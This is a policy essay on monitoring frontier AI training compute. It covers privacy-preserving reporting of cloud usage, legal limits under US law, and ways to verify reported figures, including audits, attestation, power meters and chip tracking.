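They may be too confident about the traffic. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, and two sites exchange a full copy every 500 steps during a run of 100,000 steps. That is 200 exchanges of 2 terabytes each, or 400 terabytes in all. Over 90 days this averages about 50 megabytes a second, which is little for a large data centre. AI developers also have ordinary reasons to move datasets and saved models of that size. A provider could still notice a burst every 11 hours, but the developer could avoid the bursts by spreading each transfer over a longer period.

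The assumption about identity is probably the weakest. The method adds up jobs for each customer, so ten shell companies each running a tenth of the training would look like ten unrelated customers unless the providers discovered their common owner. Lu notes that foreign customers could also lie, use stolen identity documents or buy access to accounts that a provider has already verified. An encrypted threshold test has the same weakness because it can combine only figures that carry the same code.

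The method can also raise false alarms. Each of the five large customers in the invented market performs more than 10^26 operations in three weeks. The method would flag such a customer even if it only answers users' requests, provided its jobs run on clusters big enough to count as possible training. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer runs, and think this is tolerable because few companies can afford frontier training. They analysed the method on paper and didn't test it on records from real workloads, so nobody knows how many customers it would flag.

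### Totals first, names on a trigger

A regulator could combine these methods in two stages. In the first, it would receive only totals, such as monthly accelerator-hours by region and type of work. To protect customers, it would round or add noise to any figures it published. The providers would keep the detailed records for a fixed period.

The second stage would start only when a customer met a condition written into the law, such as using more than 10^26 operations within 18 months. The encrypted threshold test would check this condition every month. When a customer met it, the regulator would learn the customer's name, total compute and providers, and would ask what the compute was for. The customer might show that it had been serving an existing model. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the regulator could apply to a court for more information.

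In the invented market, the average small customer uses 1.4 million accelerator-hours in 18 months, or 2% of the hours needed for 10^26 operations. The five large customers would pass the threshold in the first month, and the other 4,995 would stay anonymous unless some were much larger than average. The regulator would have the names of 0.1% of customers, who account for 60% of the compute.

The five large customers would cross the line every time, so the regulator might as well require regular reports from them, as the California bill would. Most of the surprises would come from customers just below the line or new ones that grew quickly. The encrypted test is most useful for finding a sixth large customer whose usage no single provider can see in full.

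The design should also limit how the two stages interact. If a region's total jumped, officials would be tempted to lower the line there to see who was responsible. Doing this repeatedly would reveal the usage of customers the design was supposed to protect. A safer rule would let officials ask providers to recheck customers' identities and ownership in the region, then run the ordinary test again.

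The threshold can't stay fixed forever, though. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability each year to about a third of the previous year's level. A threshold of 10^26 would then have to fall to about 3 × 10^25 after one year to cover equally capable models. Legislators could still protect privacy by allowing one announced change a year, which would reveal far less than a threshold that officials could change every month.

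The servers should reveal a name only if both the regulator and an independent body consent. Publishing each year how many names were revealed, and how many cases led to action, would help outsiders judge whether the trigger was too sensitive.

### Usage figures and encrypted content

Lu thinks that under American law, the government could demand figures about compute usage much more easily than the code and data that customers encrypt.

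The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this principle to the telephone numbers a person dials, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer buys the same way.

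Encrypted data is different because the customer has hidden it even from the provider. The courts have not settled whether encryption creates a reasonable expectation of privacy in the cloud. Lu cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argued in 2001 that it can't, because encryption resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment traditionally didn't protect. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since paid more attention to how people use technology. In 2018 the Court protected records of where a mobile phone had been, even though the phone company held them, because they reveal so much about a person's life.

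That decision might affect telemetry too. Lu classes usage logs as unprotected business records. But readings taken every second can reveal the architecture of a customer's model, so a customer could argue that such readings are more like location records than dialled numbers. Collecting monthly totals of accelerator-hours would be much easier to defend.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a provider can usually search its own systems for its own reasons. Several appeals courts have accepted this for companies that voluntarily scan for images of child sexual abuse, because the law requires them to report what they find but not to look for it. Lu warns that a rule forcing providers to inspect customers' workloads could make the providers agents of the government. Courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that only an algorithm has flagged, so a regulator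 would be wise to get one before examining a customer's data in response to an automatic alarm.

Foreign customers, the subject of the 2024 draft, may have weaker Fourth Amendment claims. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment did not cover a search by American agents of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits what the government can compel companies to disclose. Courts usually uphold a duty to report uncontroversial facts if reporting them isn't too burdensome. The fact that a training run took place and the amount of compute it used would probably qualify, but a judgement about whether a model could aid cyberattacks might not, which was a weakness of the draft cloud rule.

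Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech, because the software would contradict the provider's public promises about privacy. This part of the argument is less certain, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and several commentators put encryption software in the second group. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved the question.

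The totals and the threshold test need only billing data, the customer's identity and an assumed utilisation, so their legal basis is stronger. Lu acknowledges that the figures easiest to collect without invading privacy may not be the ones most closely related to danger.

### Too much surveillance, or too little

Some critics object that privacy technology makes surveillance more acceptable and therefore more common. In 2021, for example, Apple proposed to check iPhone photos against a database of known child-abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud. The cryptography would have kept Apple from learning anything about an account until the account had roughly 30 matches, much as a compute threshold test would hide a small customer's name. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that a system able to search for one kind of content could search for others,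 and that only policy would prevent this. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

A threshold test for compute would be similarly easy to extend. Once every provider submits a figure for every customer, a government could lower the line from 10^26 to 10^23, or apply a separate line to customers from one country, by changing a number. Small customers who accepted the system because they fell below the line would then lose their anonymity. Splitting the keys between the regulator and an independent body makes it harder to change the threshold secretly, but a legislature could still change it openly.

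How serious this is depends on the alternative. Providers already hold the billing records, most of which concern companies rather than private lives. The encrypted test reveals less than a rule like the 2024 draft, which would have sent names, addresses and payment details to the government. Compared with no monitoring, however, the test adds a new power to identify people. Its supporters have to justify that power on safety grounds, because the cryptography only limits its side effects.

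The opposite objection is that totals reveal too little to support an international agreement. Suppose two countries agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 operations, and one of them had an AI industry the size of the invented market. A forbidden run lasting 90 days would use about 23 million accelerator-hours a month, or 2.3% of the total. Ordinary growth could easily hide it, even if the published total were exact. The other country would have no reason to rely on that total, especially if it suspected the first country's government of helping companies cheat.

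A jointly run threshold test would be more useful. Each government would learn only the names of customers above an agreed line, which might make the test acceptable to countries that regard their AI industries as strategic assets. But the test requires common rules for identifying customers and counting operations, and Seferis and Fist see coordination between the United States, the EU and China as the main obstacle to shared reporting. The November export rule makes that harder, because a Chinese company that rents restricted chips abroad now has a strong reason to conceal who owns it. A government that suspected the other side of leaving whole clusters out of the test would also want inspectors inside the data centres.

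## Checking that the reported figures are true

Inspectors would have to look for three kinds of cheating. A provider could report a false figure, such as 280 million accelerator-hours when its billing records show 400 million. It could tamper with the meter, so that the records themselves are wrong. Or it could leave some of its chips out of the records. None of the privacy methods prevents this, because they all start from whatever number the provider enters.

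| Failure | Checks that could reveal it | What the checks disclose |
|---|---|---|
| False figure | Comparing sampled records with outside evidence; re-running sampled work | The sampled records; re-running also brings code and data into a shared secure facility |
| Tampered meter | A sensor that the provider does not control | Power or network readings, which can hint at a model's design |
| Unreported chips | Chip sales, inspections, electricity use | Where chips are and who owns them |

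*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats declared and undeclared computing as separate problems. A provider could pass every check on the work it declares while running a second, undeclared cluster.

### How privacy can hide a false total

Some of the privacy methods make cheating easier. A range proof stops a provider from entering an absurd number, but any false number within the range passes. If provider A's reported usage fell from 400 million to 280 million hours in a month, a regulator that could read each report would ask why. With an encrypted sum, the regulator would see only that the industry total fell from 1,000 million to 880 million hours, and it couldn't tell whose figure had changed.

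*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes another problem with noise, which is that whoever draws it can publish a wrong total and blame the error on chance. The publisher can't be asked to reveal the noise, because that would remove the privacy protection. Suppose the true total is 1,000 million hours and the noise has a standard deviation of 50 million. A publisher that wanted the industry to look smaller could announce 920 million, and the error would be within the 95% margin of ±98 million. Someone who knew the true totals would notice if the errors always went the same way, but the scheme is designed to hide those totals from outsiders.

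### Proving that the noise is honest

In verifiable differential privacy, the publisher proves that it drew the noise correctly without revealing the draw. The protocol uses commitments, which hide a number from everyone else and prevent the publisher from changing it. Anyone can combine commitments to several numbers into a commitment to their sum, so a checker can do arithmetic on the numbers without seeing them.

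With a trusted publisher that sees the individual figures, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Each provider publishes a commitment to its figure and sends the figure privately to the publisher.
2. The publisher chooses a long list of secret bits, publishes a commitment to each, and proves that each is either 0 or 1.
3. The publisher and the checker toss a public coin for every bit. Both commit to random numbers before revealing them, so neither can control the result.
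4. Wherever the coin comes up 1, the publisher flips the secret bit.
5. The publisher counts the ones, adds that count to the true total as noise, and releases the result with a key for the combined commitment. The checker applies the same flips to the commitments and confirms that they match the result.

The coins make the noise fair even if the publisher picked its secret bits to suit itself, because it had to fix the bits before it saw the coins. The noise stays secret because only the publisher knows the bits. In the invented market, 10,000 bits worth 1 million hours each would give noise with a standard deviation of 50 million hours. The publisher would subtract the expected total of 5,000 million hours so that the noise averages zero.

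Biswas and Cormode timed their protocol on a count with a million inputs and ε set at 1.25. Proving that the secret bits were valid took 6.6 seconds, checking the proofs took 6.7 seconds, and tossing the coins took 5.0 seconds. The remaining steps took less than half a second. These times leave out network delays, but they would be short enough for a monthly report. Stronger privacy takes longer because the number of bits grows with 1/ε², so halving ε makes the protocol take about four times as long.

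*VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) reports that this design needs more than 30 minutes at an ε of 0.001. Sun and He instead use a whole-number version of Laplace noise and build it from binary digits, each set by an independent toss of a biased coin. The work of proving then depends mainly on the number of digits in the noise, which grows much more slowly than the noise itself. Their proofs were 50 to 4,000,000 times faster to produce, with the largest gains at the smallest values of ε. The method handles sums and counts, which covers most of what a compute regulator would publish, but they have not extended it to Gaussian noise.

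These proofs also protect against faulty or malicious software. Sun and He warn that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a differential privacy library that weakens the guarantee without leaving a detectable trace in the output. Another defence is to prove the code correct. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents programs for drawing noise, with machine-checked proofs. Amazon Web Services uses these programs in its differential privacy product. Such a proof rules out errors in the program, but it does not show that a publisher used that program to produce a particular total.

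Both kinds of proof assume that the providers' figures are true, so a checker may correctly confirm that the publisher added noise properly to a false number.

### Fingerprints and random audits

To check the figures, an auditor has to look at some of the records behind them, but the provider can keep the rest private. At the end of each month, the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single digit. It computes its report from the same records. The auditor then picks entries at random, and the provider reveals only those.

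The provider can build the fingerprint as a tree. It fingerprints each entry together with a random number, so that nobody can identify an entry by guessing its contents. It then fingerprints the results in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one fingerprint remains, which it publishes. To open one entry out of a million, it shows the auditor that entry, its random number and 20 other fingerprints, which are enough to recompute the published one. The auditor learns nothing about the contents of the other 999,999 entries. The provider has to publish the fingerprint before it learns which entries the auditor will choose, because otherwise it could correct only those entries.

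Suppose 5% of the entries are false. The chance that 60 randomly chosen entries are all true is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The total number of entries hardly matters, so 60 is enough for a provider with 5,000 entries or 5 million. But if only 1% are false, the auditor needs 299 entries for the same chance, and if 0.1% are false, about 3,000.

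Compute records are especially hard to check because one false entry can distort the total. Suppose provider A has 2,000 customers and records 1 million hours for one that used 120 million. A random sample of 60 entries has only a 3% chance of including that customer. Checking the largest entries first wouldn't help, because the false entry looks small.

The auditor could start from the hardware instead, picking a chip and an hour at random and asking for the record that covers them. If provider A's chips were busy all month, about 30% of these picks would fall in hours missing from the records. Ten picks would have a 97% chance of including at least one such hour. The provider might claim that the chip was idle, so the auditor would also need power readings to check.

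The fingerprint proves only that the records have not changed since the provider published it. To judge whether an entry is true, the auditor needs evidence from someone other than the provider, such as a bank's record of payment or the customer's confirmation. That evidence is weakest when a developer runs its own chips, because the customer and the provider are the same company.

Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They note that export-control officials do not yet use these audits.

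### What attestation proves

If a provider calculates its report in a trusted execution environment, the chip can attest to which program produced the figure. Gloria Z (2026) explains the process in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. When the protected area starts up, the chip fingerprints the software loaded into it. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip maker, and includes a fresh random number from the verifier so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The verifier then compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already inspected.

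A regulator could use this to confirm that an approved program had added up a provider's billing records, without seeing them. But if the records were false, the chip would still sign the false total. The regulator also has to make sure that the fingerprint covers everything that affects the program's behaviour. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system for private AI, it identified settings outside the fingerprint as a major source of weaknesses. A program may also change after the chip has fingerprinted it.

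Attestation also covers only one protected area at a time. The operator could start a second one on the same machine to run undeclared work, and the approved program could not detect it. By Gloria Z's rough calculation, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days. Counters that measure all the work on a chip could detect the undeclared work, but researchers have shown that such counters can leak secrets from the protected area.

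Gloria Z thinks the hardest problem is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. They can't see how the maker designed and built the chip, so they have to trust that it isolates programs and reports fingerprints correctly. They also have to trust the maker with the keys, because anybody who can certify a key can produce a valid attestation without owning the chip. Several projects now publish their designs for security chips, and some of these designs are in commercial products. But outsiders can't tell from a published design whether the factory followed it.

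Experts disagree about whether hardware checks could ever satisfy rival governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board says rival governments would have to audit the hardware and software together to rule out backdoors. A national regulator dealing with companies under its own laws can accept weaker assurances.

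### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier can avoid trusting the provider's chips by repeating some of the work elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips have done. The verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a second data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. If the results match, the provider can argue that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

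A verifier could repeat a sample of users' requests to measure how much computation they needed. This could reveal lies that a billing audit would miss. For example, a provider might truthfully report that 20,000 chips were busy for a month but falsely claim that they spent all that time answering users' requests.

Sampling keeps the amount of computation manageable. Re-running 1% of all work in the invented market would take 10 million accelerator-hours a month, or about 13,900 chips running around the clock. But if the verifier sampled 60 pieces of work, each equal to an hour on 100 chips, it would need only 6,000 accelerator-hours, which nine chips could supply in a month. As with the records, the verifier would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece if 5% were false.

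Running the same AI workload twice does not always give exactly the same output, so the verifier has to distinguish harmless variation from cheating. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation and call for research on detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

Re-running is the most intrusive of these checks because the code, the data and often the model have to enter the trusted data centre. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that such a facility would be hard to establish between rival states. But it would be small, so it would be easier to guard and inspect than every provider's chips. A provider's customers would have good reason to object to re-running for a routine monthly total, so the method is better suited to a dispute about one very large customer.

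### Meters outside the chip

A provider controls the software that reads its chips' telemetry, so a verifier may want a separate meter on the power cable or the network connection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters that could detect tampering and attest to their own readings without revealing the code or data.

Kimpson tested a current sensor against training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared work on the same chip, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is good for one chip, but a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. A regulator would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on an alarm.

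A power record alone is a poor guide to how much computation took place. Kimpson and colleagues found that if the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions, the largest amount of hidden work it can't rule out falls from 116% to 5.9% of the machine's capacity. In a cluster of 20,000 of the example chips, 5.9% would still be enough to perform 10^25 operations in about 98 days. The calculation assumes that the declared work ran, which can't be confirmed with a power meter.

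*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. The verifier would then have far fewer devices to protect than if it attached one to every chip. The monitoring is meant to detect undeclared work on a known cluster, and the paper explicitly leaves undeclared chips to other methods.

### Chips that nobody reports

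A regulator can't meter or audit a data centre it doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A regulator could add up sales, subtract exports and scrapped chips, and compare the result with what providers report.

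The comparison would be rough. The invented market's 1,000 million accelerator-hours a month equal about 1.4 million chips running nonstop. A 5% error in the regulator's count would be about 70,000 chips, enough for three runs on 20,000 chips each. The regulator would probably notice if provider A omitted the 167,000 chips that serve one of the largest customers, but it could easily miss a single smaller cluster.

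Sales records also have gaps. Avellar and Grunewald explain that many AI chips pass through server builders, distributors and a large number of small resellers. American export records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many are in a particular building today. Inspectors can still use the records to learn which serial numbers to look for.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, to stand in for servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the labels.

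A less intrusive check measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. This reveals roughly where the chip is but not what it is doing, and it works only once the chip is installed and connected.

Regulators can also check large totals against electricity use. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips, the invented industry would draw about 1.4 gigawatts. With annual energy returns like those in the European Union, a regulator could spot a provider that used twice as much power as its reported hours implied. But a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips would add only 20 megawatts, which a large company might attribute to cooling or ordinary servers. Satellite images can show that a company is building a data centre but not how many hours its chips run, and Baker and colleagues treat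 them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that power and satellite data can reveal very large sites but may miss small, dispersed ones. Rahman recommends chip registries and whistleblower programmes to help detect these smaller sites.

Employees might expose any of the three kinds of cheating. Concealing a large cluster or keeping two sets of records would probably require help from engineers and finance staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Such a programme can limit what employees disclose and keep their reports from the public, so it need not expose a company's other secrets.

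### Company auditors and open telemetry

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary, and the first minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027, cover internal controls. If the auditors' work included compute, they could compare a sample of each company's records with its meters and invoices, then give the government only their conclusion. Nvidia's sales records would be especially useful for finding unreported chips.

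The list leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, so it would not cover the whole cloud market. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may also prefer lenient ones. A regulator could reduce this problem by accrediting the auditors, assigning them to companies and choosing the random samples itself. Avellar and Grunewald note that no accreditation system yet exists for auditors of chip exports.

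A contrary proposal is to publish telemetry, starting with publicly funded computing centres. These centres know which workloads their chips run and have fewer commercial secrets to protect. They could publish power, temperature and other readings, labelled as training, serving or non-AI work. Anybody could then test a detector on large real workloads and measure its error rates.

Open publication would let regulators learn what honest records from a large cluster look like before they had to judge a company's secret ones. It would not reveal whether a private company had lied, because participation would be voluntary and the companies of most concern could stay out. The operators could also forge readings from their own software.
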